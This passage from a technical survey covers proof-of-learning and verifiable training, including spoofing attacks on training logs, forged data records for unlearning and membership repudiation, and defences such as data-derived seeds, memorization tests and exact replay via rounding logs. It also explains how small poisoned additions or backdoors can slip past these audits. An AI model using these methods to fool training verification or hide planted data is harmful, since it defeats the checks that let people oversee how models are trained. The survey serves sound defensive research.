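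| | Honest | Honest, small learning rate | Spoof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of logged update | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| Length of replayed update | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Distance between the two results | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Fixed tolerance of 0.7 | accept | accept | accept |
| Scaled tolerance | 2.0: accept | 0.02: accept | 0.0001: reject |

Zhang and colleagues had suggested tightening the tolerance toward the end of training, when honest errors shrink, but conceded that a thief could respond by placing the later checkpoints closer together. Closer checkpoints don't help the thief against the scaled rule, because its tolerance shrinks along with the updates. With $\alpha = 1$, the rule rejected both the vanishing-learning-rate attack and the altered-data attack. In all five trials, it also accepted a model that Fang and colleagues had trained honestly with a learning rate 100 times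 smaller than usual.

Unlike the fixed tolerance, the scaled rule also limits the angle between the logged and replayed updates. This limit is loose, since $\alpha = 1$ allows an angle of up to 60 degrees.

### Choosing what the verifier replays

The other 2022 attack, "blindfold top-$Q$", is a working version of the one Jia and colleagues had foreseen, in which the thief supplies the $Q$ large updates per epoch that the verifier will replay. The thief again draws a line from a random start to the stolen weights and marks one point on it for each epoch. From each point, the thief runs $Q$ genuine training intervals with a large learning rate to produce $Q$ large, valid updates. The thief then fills the rest of the epoch with invented checkpoints leading to the next point, spaced so that every invented update is smaller than the genuine ones.

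With $s$ steps per epoch, the attack takes an average of $1 + 3kQ/s$ forward passes per logged step, or about 1.04 for $Q = 5$, a checkpoint at every step and 390 steps per epoch. Fang and colleagues tested the attack at $Q = 5$, and the verifier always chose the five genuine updates. The thief has to know $Q$, since a verifier who replays even one more update per epoch will check an invented one.

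Fang and colleagues write that the scaled tolerance stops all known attacks. This claim is too broad, because a tolerance matters only for updates that the verifier replays. The scaled rule would reject the invented updates in this spoof, but a verifier who ranks updates by size never replays them. The extra random checks that Jia and colleagues suggested would solve this problem. In the example above, 385 of every 390 steps are invented, so one random replay finds an invented step about 99% of the time. The verifier still needs the ranking to catch a single large jump.

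### Why robustness remains unproved

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove proof-of-learning robust. Stopping every published attack does not show that no other attack could succeed with little compute. Part of the problem is noise. Each step has a smallest tolerance that accepts enough honest updates and a largest tolerance that keeps the acceptance of false updates below a desired rate. If the first is larger than the second, no tolerance meets both requirements. Nobody can calculate either number.

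Spot checks are safe only if the checked updates are representative, meaning that an invalid update anywhere in the log implies an invalid one among those checked. Selecting updates by size doesn't ensure this, because it measures each update in isolation. Fang and colleagues don't know how to find a representative subset and regard the question as equivalent to open problems about how deep networks learn.

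Fang and colleagues also looked for a cheap way to use the final weights to make a fully valid log, which would pass even if the verifier replayed every step exactly. They did not find one:

- They checked whether a thief could get closer to the stolen model by choosing which training examples to use, and in what order. From both a fresh and a pre-trained starting point, a step on any single example in the dataset moved the weights further away.
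- They optimized synthetic data to pull the weights toward the stolen model. The pull and the ordinary training loss mostly worked against each other.
- They gave the thief a custom optimizer that combines past updates so as to approach the stolen weights. The distance did fall, but it was still far from zero after 200 epochs, the length of the honest run.

They believe no such method currently exists, but say advances in learning theory could produce one. For now, they recommend relying more on cryptography, particularly by making the prover commit to all the data before the verifier chooses what to check. This also hinders forging, in which a prover names other data that give nearly the same updates. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes this approach, making the trainer commit in advance to both the data and the course of training.

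### Picking the owner without seeing the data

Yunpeng Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023 checking only statistical properties of the checkpoints, to avoid exposing training data to the verifier. Chang, Jiang and colleagues broke this scheme in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2025) by running training backward. The attacker trains the stolen model on wrongly labeled data, with an added penalty for distance from the initial weights of the faked run, until it reaches those weights. The saved models, placed in reverse order, look like a normal training run.

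The statistical scheme compares six properties. In a test on CIFAR-10, the honest and forged logs had the same values for five of them. The sixth, the largest distance between neighboring checkpoints, should be smaller for the honest log, but it was 0.021 for the honest log and 0.019 for the forged one. The scheme's designers had assumed that the thief had at most a tenth of the training data and didn't know the initial weights, and that a checkpoint was saved after every epoch. Chang and colleagues gave the thief all the data and the original random seed, and saved a checkpoint only every five epochs. Those conditions are reasonable for a model trained on public data, but harder than the ones the scheme was designed for.

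Chang and colleagues then propose their own check, based on the idea that an honest log contains more information about the training data than a forged one. The verifier receives the checkpoints and the training program but no data. It creates a small set of synthetic images and adjusts them until training on them leads from one logged checkpoint to a later one. Researchers developed this method, called trajectory matching, to compress datasets. The verifier then trains three new models on the synthetic images and measures their accuracy on real test images. If several people claim the model, the verifier awards it to the one whose log gives the highest accuracy.

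They tested this against seven forged logs. Two came from training with a penalty for distance from the stolen model. Jia and colleagues had dismissed this method because the penalty would be visible in the logged loss function, but Chang and colleagues assume that the prover submits a compiled program, in which the verifier can't easily see it. The other forgeries were the vanishing-learning-rate attack, two straight-line interpolations and two backward runs. The table gives the honest log's accuracy divided by that of the most successful forgery, for different numbers of synthetic images. If the ratio is below 1, the verifier attributes the model to the forger.

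| Model and dataset | 10 images | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 | – |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 | – |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.94 | 1.09 | – |
| Small network, CIFAR-100 | – | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | – | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | – | – | 1.26 | 1.41 |

With the largest set of synthetic images, the honest log won in all six settings. With smaller sets it often lost, and a verifier in a real dispute could not work out how many images are enough, because it would have no log known to be honest to test against. The steering attack usually came closest to winning because it most resembles honest training. The vanishing-learning-rate attack, which the fixed tolerance cannot catch, lost by a factor of 1.19 to 9.

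Chang and colleagues support the method with a theorem, but the theorem assumes that thieves can't train with less computation without using the stolen model, and that finding data to produce a chosen update takes more computation than a training step. These assumptions are close to the questions that Fang and colleagues left open. The method only ranks rival claims and has no threshold for accepting a single log. Chang and colleagues did not test it on language models, where they expect the verifier's workload to be a problem.

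### Chained watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the owner trains into a model's weights to identify the model later. *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a series of watermarks in place of replay. It divides training into stretches called shards. For each shard, the prover computes a watermark from a hash of the previous shard's final weights, the shard's number, the prover's identity and a secret number from the verifier. The prover then trains until the weights contain the watermark clearly enough, adds random noise to other weights to protect the training data, saves the model and starts the next shard.

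To check a shard, the verifier requests two neighboring saved models, computes the expected watermark from the earlier one, and looks for it in the later one. It also measures the later model's accuracy on a public test set. The verifier doesn't need the training data or have to repeat any training. A forger can't replace just one shard, because changing its weights changes the watermark that the next shard should contain.

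Deng and colleagues tested PoLO on image classifiers and on BERT, an early language model. Checking a proof took between 1.5% and 10% of the computation that replay would need, and forging one took between 1.1 and 4 times as much computation as making an honest one. At the lower figure, a forger whose computing power costs 10% less than the honest prover's would break even. The estimate covers only two kinds of forgery, both of which Deng and colleagues devised.

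PoLO also provides different evidence from a replay. A successful check shows that someone with the right secret trained a pattern into the weights and that the model works, but it doesn't show which data they used. Unlike the 2021 scheme, PoLO changes the model, because the model has to be trained to carry the watermark as well as to perform the task.

Deng and colleagues want to pay provers for each verified shard, so they consider how a greedy prover might inflate the count. A higher learning rate embeds watermarks faster and produces more shards from the same work. They therefore make the payment depend on final accuracy as well, which a very high learning rate would reduce. For groups, they describe a relay in which participants train the model in turn. Their scheme would be harder to apply to an open run that averages updates. In the invented run, for example, each contributor's watermark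 would be mixed with the updates of 29 others at the end of every round.

### Spoofing in an open run

Most of these attacks forge a log that ends at the weights of a stolen model. A contributor to an open run who wants credit for work not done has more freedom, because the forged log can end at any weights. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), which treats training as paid work, therefore widens the definition of a spoof to include any invalid log that passes verification, whether or not the model is correct. But the contributor can also be more constrained than the thief, who chooses the learning rate, the number of steps and the data freely, because the organizer of an open run can fix all three.

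| Attack | Needs a stolen final model? | Use to a contributor who wants unearned credit |
|---|---|---|
| Altered data | Yes | Little. It needs a free choice of data, and each spoofed step costs more than an honest one |
| Vanishing learning rate | Yes, as published | None if the organizer sets the learning rate and the tolerance is smaller than an honest update |
| Large valid updates that attract the checks | Yes, as published | Considerable if the contributor can predict which steps the organizer will replay |
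| Steering or backward training | Yes | None |
| Copying another participant's log | No | Considerable unless each contributor has different data or a different seed |

The altered-data attack doesn't help a contributor in the hypothetical run, who must submit 100 steps per round and so can't shorten the log. It saved the thief computation by replacing 78,000 steps with a few thousand, even though each of the new steps took more computation.

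Drawing the checks to honestly trained intervals works better for a dishonest contributor than for a model thief. Suppose each contributor saves a checkpoint every 10 steps, and the organizer replays the interval with the largest change. In a round of ten intervals, a contributor can train honestly for one, invent the other nine with smaller changes, and skip 90% of the work without needing a large learning rate. If the organizer instead picks an interval at random after the contributor submits the log, it does the same amount of work and catches this cheat nine times out of ten, provided the tolerance is tight enough to reject an invented interval. A contributor could fake only one interval per round, which skips 10% of the work and passes 90% of the time, but the chance of passing 30 rounds in a row is about 4%.

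A contributor doesn't need a stolen model to copy work either. If two contributors may train on the same batches from the same shared weights, one can wait for the other's update and submit it under a different key. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* addresses this by making the random seed depend on the prover's identity, so a copied log fails because the copier's seed would have produced a different run.

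The scaled tolerance also needs adjusting for open runs. Suppose the organizer replays contributor 17's whole 100-step round with $\alpha = 1$, and each training step moves the weights one unit in the same direction. If the contributor stops after 55 steps, the submitted update is 55 units long and the replayed one is 100. The difference is 45, which is less than the length of the shorter update, so the organizer accepts an update that took little more than half the work. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the contributor would have to run at least 91 steps, but the organizer could use a rule this strict only if honest replays on different hardware agreed to within 10% of the update.

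## Proving which data was used: forged records and committed data orders

The spoofs described so far fabricate records of training that never happened. A forger instead trains the model but falsifies the data in the log, listing examples that would have given nearly the same updates as the ones the run used. Because the checkpoints are genuine, every replay can succeed even though the logged data is wrong.

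### Different batches, nearly the same update

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) approaches this problem through privacy law. People in the European Union can withdraw their data, and a company that has trained a model on it may then have to remove its effect on the model, which researchers call unlearning. The sure method is to retrain from scratch without the data. To avoid the expense, a company could keep the old model and produce a log that omits the withdrawn data.

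Such a log is possible because a training step uses only the average gradient of its batch. Suppose a model has one weight, and the two examples in a batch have gradients 3 and 5. The average is 4, so a batch with gradients 2 and 6 would move the weight by the same amount. In a real model, the averages must match for every weight at once, which is much harder, but the forger only needs to come within the tolerance.

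Write $g(W, B)$ for the weights after one training step from $W$ on batch $B$. Another dataset $D'$ can stand in for the real one if, for every step $t$, it contains a batch $B'_t$ with

$$\lVert W_{t+1} - g(W_t, B'_t) \rVert \le \epsilon.$$

The attack is a simple search. The forger trains normally and keeps all the checkpoints. For each batch that contains an unwanted example, the forger draws many random batches from the remaining data, computes the step each would produce, and logs the batch whose step is closest to the original. The verifier restarts from a genuine checkpoint every time, which keeps errors from accumulating in replays of forged logs as well as honest ones.

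Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company cannot prove it did not use certain data by showing the model's weights or a plausible series of training steps that produces them. It can only prove that it ran a particular procedure, and they suggest using verifiable computation to do so.

They took the idea from an earlier attack that manipulates training only by changing the order of the data. By choosing which clean examples go into a batch, an attacker can approximate a gradient of their choice and teach the model behavior that the dataset does not contain. A contributor to an open run who picks their own batches from an approved dataset could in principle do the same, and the data hashes would show only approved examples. The organizer therefore has a reason to fix the order of the data as well as its content.

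### Denying that an example was in the training set

A membership inference attack uses a model's behavior to guess whether a particular example was in its training data. These attacks usually rely on models doing better on examples they trained on. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed how a model owner could deny a correct guess with a forged log, which the paper calls a proof of repudiation, describing training on the same dataset without that example.

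Repeating the search for every example in a dataset would take too much computation. Kong and colleagues reuse the forged batches for many examples, which makes the method about 1,000 times more efficient. They produced valid repudiations for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, and tested them against five standard membership inference attacks. The method fails for outliers, presumably because no other example has a similar gradient. Kong and colleagues prove that such a repudiation is impossible for linear models.

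A repudiation shows that the owner could have reached nearly the same weights without the example, not that they did, so calling it a "proof" overstates it. Kong and colleagues claim only that it raises reasonable doubt. A repudiation would be much less convincing if the owner had already published a commitment to data that included the example.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that these attacks are weak evidence because nobody can draw a fair sample of comparable unused examples after the fact. It recommends planting a canary instead. The data's owner picks one string at random from, say, 1,000 equally likely ones, and puts only that one into the data. If the trained model fits that string better than the other 999, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 1,000. The organizer of an open run could put canaries into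 batches to check that contributors trained on them. A random string is also an outlier, so a contributor would probably find it hard to forge a log without training on it. But a canary can't show that a contributor used no other data.

### How close a forged batch can get

Whether a record can be forged depends on the verifier's tolerance, and researchers disagree about how much to allow. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, 2023) gives quickly checkable conditions under which no other set of examples leads to exactly the same weights. The conditions held at every checkpoint sampled, including ones the earlier method had labeled forgeable. Baluta compares an unforgeable training step to a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output, and hopes courts could use such a test in disputes between artists and AI companies.

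A simple proof of this kind applies when the gradients of all the examples in a dataset are linearly independent, meaning that no gradient is a combination of the others. Two different batches of the same size then can't have the same average gradient. Linear independence is possible whenever the model has at least as many weights as the dataset has examples, as ResNet-20 does for CIFAR-10.

This argument covers only exact matches. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, object that a verifier without the original hardware can't demand zero error. They therefore measured how large honest errors are and whether forged batches can hide among them. They trained four models, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, on tables, images and text, and replayed every step ten times. For LeNet, the digit-reading network, the largest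 errors in a single step were roughly:

| Replay of LeNet | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Same GPU, deterministic operations | 0 |
| Same GPU, ordinary settings | 0.00000001 |
| Different GPU, ordinary settings | 0.0000001 |
| Different GPU, deterministic operations | 0.000001 |
| 16-bit "bfloat16" arithmetic | 0.00007 |

They then ran the published forging attacks. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the forged error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit arithmetic and about 100 times in bfloat16. Replacing one example in a large batch was easier because the other examples stay the same, but the forged error varied widely, from ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest error.

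Most of this variation came from how well the model already handled the example. If the example's loss is low, its gradient is small and almost any other easy example can replace it. But an example appears once in every epoch, so the forger also has to replace it early in training, when most gradients are large and replacement is difficult.

Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing attacks cannot fool a verifier who has measured the errors in honest replays. *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think*, an earlier workshop paper, reached the same conclusion. I put less weight on this conclusion for large language models, which developers mostly train in bfloat16. In that format, forging one example in a batch of 100 sometimes gave an error of the same order of magnitude as the error in an honest replay.

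The verifier also has to know what hardware the prover used. In their example, a verifier with an RTX 4090 graphics card measures an error of 0.00000001 and sets the tolerance there, then rejects an honest log from a Tesla V100, whose error can be 100 times as large. A loose tolerance lets forgeries through again. Jia and colleagues' figures for ResNet-20 imply an honest error of about 0.07 for one step, tens of thousands of times larger than any that Suliman and colleagues measured in 32-bit arithmetic. A tolerance that large would probably admit forged batches, since the published attacks reach errors far below 1. Later replay schemes such as *OVIG* (2026) still allow for small differences between honest devices. More recent systems try to solve the problem by making different machines produce identical results.

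Even a verifier that could replay training perfectly would rely partly on known attacks being weak. Suliman and colleagues show that, for fully connected networks, finding an exact forgery amounts to solving a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. Most of these solutions aren't valid data, since an image needs pixel values between 0 and 255. They conjecture, but have not proved, that finding a valid one is computationally infeasible. A forger may also have more freedom than the tested attacks use. *zkUnlearner* (2025) allows the substitute batch to differ in size from the original, and *The Measure of Deception* (2025) considers replacing the entire batch even if only one example is unwanted.

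Nguyen and colleagues have the trainer publish a Merkle root of each epoch's checkpoints and batch numbers before the verifier chooses which stretches of training to replay, so the trainer can't rewrite the log after an accusation. But a forger needs only the current checkpoint and batch to search for a substitute batch, and can therefore do so during training and commit to the substitutes. To prevent this, the verifier has to know which batch belongs to which step before training begins.

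### A seed made from the data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a way to fix the order of the training data in advance. Its goal, proof-of-training-data, is stricter than proof-of-learning. The 2021 proof-of-learning scheme has to resist only adversaries who use less computation than honest training, but a company that trained on forbidden data might pay for a second training run to hide it. Proof-of-training-data therefore requires the verifier to reject a false dataset, with high probability, from any adversary using a feasible amount of computation.

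The prover hands over a training transcript, which contains the ordered data, the settings and code, and the checkpoints. The transcript must be unique, meaning that the prover can't find another dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training. It must also be faithful, meaning that the checkpoints came from training on the stated data.

For uniqueness, the prover computes the random seed from the dataset itself:

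$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the examples, $\circ$ joins strings end to end, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number that the prover may choose to run several experiments on the same data. One public pseudorandom generator turns $s$ into the starting weights, and another turns it into the order of the examples. The prover holds out the last examples in that order as validation data. The verifier can recompute everything from the hashes.

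Suppose a dataset has six documents and the seed puts them in the order 4, 1, 6, 3, 2, 5. The prover trains in that order and later wants to claim that document 3 was slightly different:

1. Changing one comma in document 3 gives it an unrelated hash.
2. The joined string of hashes now differs, so its hash, the seed, is also unrelated to the old one.
3. The new seed gives new starting weights and a new shuffle, say 2, 5, 1, 6, 4, 3.
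4. The saved checkpoints came from the old order, so they don't fit the new one anywhere.

Without this scheme, a forger has to replace only the batches that contain the unwanted example and can search freely for substitutes. With it, the forger has to explain every checkpoint with a batch determined by the new seed. Trying different values of $s_{\text{rand}}$ helps little, because they give only about 4.3 billion possible orders, while even 1,000 documents can be ordered in more than $10^{2{,}500}$ ways.

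The seed also blocks the altered-data attack of Zhang and colleagues. To construct an example that produces a chosen update, the attacker has to know the model's weights when it trains on that example, but those weights depend on the seed, which depends on the example. Choi and colleagues know of no way to construct examples that work regardless of the weights, though they don't rule it out.

The prover might still look for a seed whose random starting weights lead to the desired model. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless for deep networks. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, and a layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ orderings. Training from a reordered start ends at correspondingly reordered weights, so there are enormously many equally likely sets of final weights. The argument requires most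 of these sets to be far apart. It fails for linear models, which end near the same weights from any start, and Choi and colleagues leave the exact conditions under which it holds to later work.

### The memorization test

The seed shows that a dataset and an order belong together, but the prover could still have trained on other data. Replaying everything would show whether it did, but that requires a second training run. Choi and colleagues found a test that takes less compute, which uses the fact that models briefly do better on text they have just trained on.

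For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they define memorization as the average loss on the validation data $D_v$ minus the loss on the example:

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[\mathcal{L}(d', W)\big] - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

Subtracting from the validation loss removes the general improvement that training brings to all text. What remains is the extra improvement on this example. The test also looks at how much memorization rose since the previous checkpoint:

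$$\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d, i) = \mathcal{M}(d, W_i) - \mathcal{M}(d, W_{i-1})$$

Each training step lowers the loss on its own batch in particular. Later steps serve other batches and partly undo this, so the effect is largest at the next checkpoint and then fades. With invented numbers, for documents that the model trained on between checkpoints 4 and 5:

| | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 | Checkpoint 6 |
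|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss on validation documents | 3.40 | 3.37 | 3.35 |
| Average loss on these documents | 3.40 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Memorization | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Change since previous checkpoint | – | +0.06 | −0.03 |

To test a claimed order, the verifier samples documents from one segment, the stretch of data between two checkpoints, and counts how many have a larger rise in memorization than the median training document. If the claimed segment were wrong, each document would have an even chance of exceeding the median, and the probability that at least 70 of 100 would do so is about 4 in 100,000. The test can show which segment a document belongs to, but not its position within that segment.

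The verifier can also estimate how much of the data the prover skipped. Let $F$ be the share of documents whose rise in memorization is lower than that of, say, 90% of the validation documents. If the prover skipped a fraction $\kappa$ of segment $\Pi_i$, the skipped documents should behave like validation documents, so

$$F(\Pi_i) = (1-\kappa)\,F(\text{trained}) + \kappa\,F(D_v), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \kappa \le \frac{F(\Pi_i)}{F(D_v)}.$$

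By construction, $F(D_v)$ is about 10%. If only 1% of honestly trained documents rise so little, an honest segment has a ratio of 0.1, and a segment with half its documents skipped has a ratio of 0.55. The ratio is only an upper limit on the fraction skipped, so a high value doesn't prove that the prover skipped anything, but it gives the verifier a reason to replay that segment.

### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

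Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the 18,000-step run into 18 segments. They also examined Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. EleutherAI, which developed Pythia, had published the exact order of their training data.

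On average, memorization of a segment was highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it. The effect persisted when GPT-2 trained on the same data twice, disappeared when the checkpoints were compared with a random data order, and was clearer in larger models. It was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is small.

They simulated four attacks on GPT-2's log:

| Attack | What the prover does | What gives it away |
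|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Switches to the checkpoints of another run after checkpoint 9 | A large jump in the weights, and no memorization of the earlier segments afterwards |
| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints on a straight line after checkpoint 5 | No peak in memorization for the invented segments |
| Data subtraction | Skips 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | The upper limit on skipped data is higher than for an honest segment |
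| Data addition | Secretly trains on extra data in one segment | An unusually large weight change, then a failed replay |

The interpolation test improves on earlier checks. The prover can choose the invented checkpoints so that the validation loss looks normal, but the verifier can still detect the missing memorization pattern by testing only 1% of the data. The prover could create the pattern by briefly training each invented checkpoint on its segment. Choi and colleagues expect this training to show up as extra movement of the weights, but they did not test this.

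The memorization test cannot find added data, because the verifier doesn't know which extra documents to try. Choi and colleagues instead look at the size of the weight changes and replay suspicious segments. They divide the replay error by the length of the update, much as Fang and colleagues do. They note that a prover could hide the jump in the size of the weight changes by leaving out some declared data for every piece of secret data it adds. The test for skipped data is meant to flag such segments for replay.

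They report that the new tests take 1.3% of the compute used in the original training. The verifier samples 1% of each segment and computes losses on the equivalent of four such samples: the segment's documents at two checkpoints, other training documents, and validation documents. Computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or 1.3%. This excludes replay. In the GPT-2 run, replaying a single segment would add 1/18 of the training compute, or 5.6%, and a randomly chosen segment would have a 1 in 18 chance of being the one with the added data.

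### Small additions and unknown data

Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't catch small additions of data and so can't spot inserted backdoors. The smallest addition they tested in the GPT-2 run was 5% of a segment of about 490 million tokens, or roughly 25 million tokens of computer code. A few hundred poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each would be a much smaller addition, totaling less than 1 million tokens. The protocol also misses small direct changes to the weights, and a prover might disguise large changes by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while.

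The other main limit is that computing the seed requires the complete dataset before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training examples, so there is nothing to hash in advance. Online learning has the same problem because data arrive during the run. If the data arrive in large batches, the prover can compute a new seed for each batch. An open run could use this variant by fixing the pool of data before each round. It fails for small pools, because the prover could try every possible order.

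An organizer who assigns the data doesn't need the contributor to compute the seed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* commits to the dataset first and then draws batches from a shared seed, so the verifier can work out which examples belong to each step. In the invented run of 30 contributors, the organizer could derive contributor 17's batches for round 412 from the dataset's Merkle root, the round number and the contributor's key. Contributor 17 then couldn't choose batches to forge a record or manipulate the order, but could still add undeclared examples.

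Liu and Sharma address the problem of added data most directly. Their software commits to each batch as training uses it, so it doesn't need the whole dataset in advance, and it replays a random sample of updates. They say it can handle any self-contained update of the weights, but they tested it on ordinary language-model training, not reinforcement learning. When it replayed 1% of updates, it detected added data that the memorization test missed, and it almost always detected attacks of the size that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. For a model with 2 billion weights, the software made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory.

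A fingerprint of the model's weights links each record to the next. The software computes it by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashing the result. Liu and Sharma tried to evade this check by optimizing the weights to change the model's answers on chosen text while keeping the fingerprint constant. The fingerprint still detected every meaningful change they produced.

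Their detection rates assume that the attacker spreads the added data evenly over the run. If the software replays each update with probability 1%, the chance of catching at least one of $k$ dishonest updates is

$$1 - 0.99^k.$$

The chance of catching an attacker is 95% with 300 dishonest updates but 5% with five, so an attacker who can fit the poison into a few updates would usually escape. So few updates may not be enough, though, because later training may weaken the behavior. The practical version also relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy the program's code or imitate it. A trainer who extracted its signing secrets could produce valid records for any data.

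Choi and colleagues' verifier has to see the weights, code and training data, which many developers would refuse to show. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests running the replays and memorization tests in a data center that all parties trust. It also proposes that chips occasionally save a signed snapshot of the weights in their memory, so that the verifier can compare the log with evidence the trainer did not select. It rates the feasibility of this chip logging as medium and estimates that it would take one to five years. In an open run, the contributors own the chips, so the snapshots would be only as trustworthy as the chips' protection against tampering by their owners.

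## Exact replay, disputes and cryptographic proof since 2024

A verifier who can repeat training bit for bit needs no tolerance and rejects the log if the hash of the replayed weights differs from the logged hash. The vanishing-learning-rate spoof depends on a fixed tolerance, so it would fail in any interval the verifier replayed. A forger would need other data that produce exactly the same weights, not just nearly the same ones.

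Exact replay also reduces the need for saved checkpoints. Errors no longer build up from step to step, so the verifier doesn't have to restart from saved weights as often, and the log can hold 32-byte hashes in place of most checkpoints. The verifier must still choose its spot checks unpredictably.

### Why extra precision is not enough

GPUs get different results because they add the same numbers in different orders and round after each addition. Computing with more digits than the result needs and then rounding the extra digits away usually removes the differences. But *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, gives three numbers for which it doesn't: 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2.

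| Order of addition | Sum in 32 bits | Rounded to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10.02 + 13.16…, then + 0.2 | 23.3828144 | 23.390625 |
| 10.02 + 0.2, then + 13.16… | 23.3828125 | 23.375 |

In the 16-bit format, 23.375 and 23.390625 are adjacent values, with a midpoint of 23.3828125. Adding the numbers in one order gives exactly the midpoint, which the computer rounds down to 23.375, while the other order gives a sum just above it, which the computer rounds up to 23.390625. Rounding turns a difference of 0.0000019 between the two sums into one about 8,000 times larger.

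Such cases are rare, but one training step in Srivastava and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment involves about 92 million roundings, and a single mismatch affects every later step. When they trained in 64-bit arithmetic and simply rounded to 32 bits after each layer, the models on different GPUs still diverged.

### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer record which way it rounded, so that an auditor with a different GPU can copy the decision. Suppose both round to whole numbers, and the trainer computes 4.501 and rounds up to 5, while the auditor computes 4.499 and would round down to 4. Because the trainer recorded "up", the auditor also takes 5.

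But copying every decision would cause new errors. If the trainer computes 5.001 and the auditor computes 4.999, both get 5 by ordinary rounding, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 4. The trainer therefore records a direction only for values near the midpoint between two rounded values, and records "ignore" for the rest. This works if two GPUs never differ by more than the chosen threshold allows. Srivastava and colleagues found a sufficient threshold by measurement, but Gensyn objects that nothing guarantees the errors will stay small enough.

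The trainer also hashes the weights every few steps and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes. The scheme is called "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless it has a reason for doubt. In that case, an auditor retrains the model using the trainer's rounding log and builds its own tree. If the two roots match, so do all the checkpoints. If they differ, the auditor compares the trees from the top down, each time following the half that contains the earliest difference. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten comparisons find the interval where the two runs first differ. A judge then repeats only that interval to see who is wrong, so an auditor can't win just by alleging fraud. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

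Srivastava and colleagues tested every pairing of three Nvidia GPU types (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). They trained ResNet-50 (23 million weights) from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million weights) on Shakespeare. With the rounding log, the trainer and auditor ended with identical weights every time.

| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
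| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed rounding log | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Corrections the auditor had to make | about 25 | about 21 |

The trainer therefore takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as without the method, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. The slowdown compared with ordinary training is probably greater. Eight seconds is very slow for a GPT-2 batch of 512 tokens, which suggests that the baseline already used 64-bit arithmetic. These GPUs perform 64-bit arithmetic at a small fraction of their 32-bit speed, so ordinary training would have been much faster.

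The storage comparison is also too favorable to the rounding log. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that saving a GPT-2 checkpoint would take 2.78 GB per step, more than 140 times as much as the log. But ResNet-50's weights take about 92 MB in 32-bit format, so its log saves no space. The log also grows with batch size, unlike a checkpoint. At 20 MB per 512 tokens, the log for a 100,000-token batch would take about 4 GB per step, more than the GPT-2 checkpoint.

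The auditor used only about 21 of this log's 92 million entries, so nearly all of it is unnecessary. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded away five more bits, the auditor needed no corrections and the models were just as accurate, though training took longer. A method for predicting which entries matter would make the log far smaller, but they leave this to later work.

Random number generation also caused differences between GPUs. Given the same seed, PyTorch, the training software, produced the same numbers on every GPU only for lists of up to 40,960 entries. One older card deviated at 40,961 entries, and the RTX 2080 Ti at 69,633. Srivastava and colleagues solved this by generating longer lists in pieces. If an open run logged only the seed, its log would not capture these differences.

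The rounding log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. If the trainer knows the auditor's GPU and finds $n$ values near a midpoint, it can choose among $2^n$ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because the models are all close together. In their tests, changing the GPU moved the final weights by 1.1 units, while changing the data order moved them by 133. But under their published rule, the auditor follows a recorded direction without checking that its own value is near a midpoint. An auditor should add that check, because otherwise a trainer could record false directions for millions of ordinary values.

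### Fixing the order of the arithmetic

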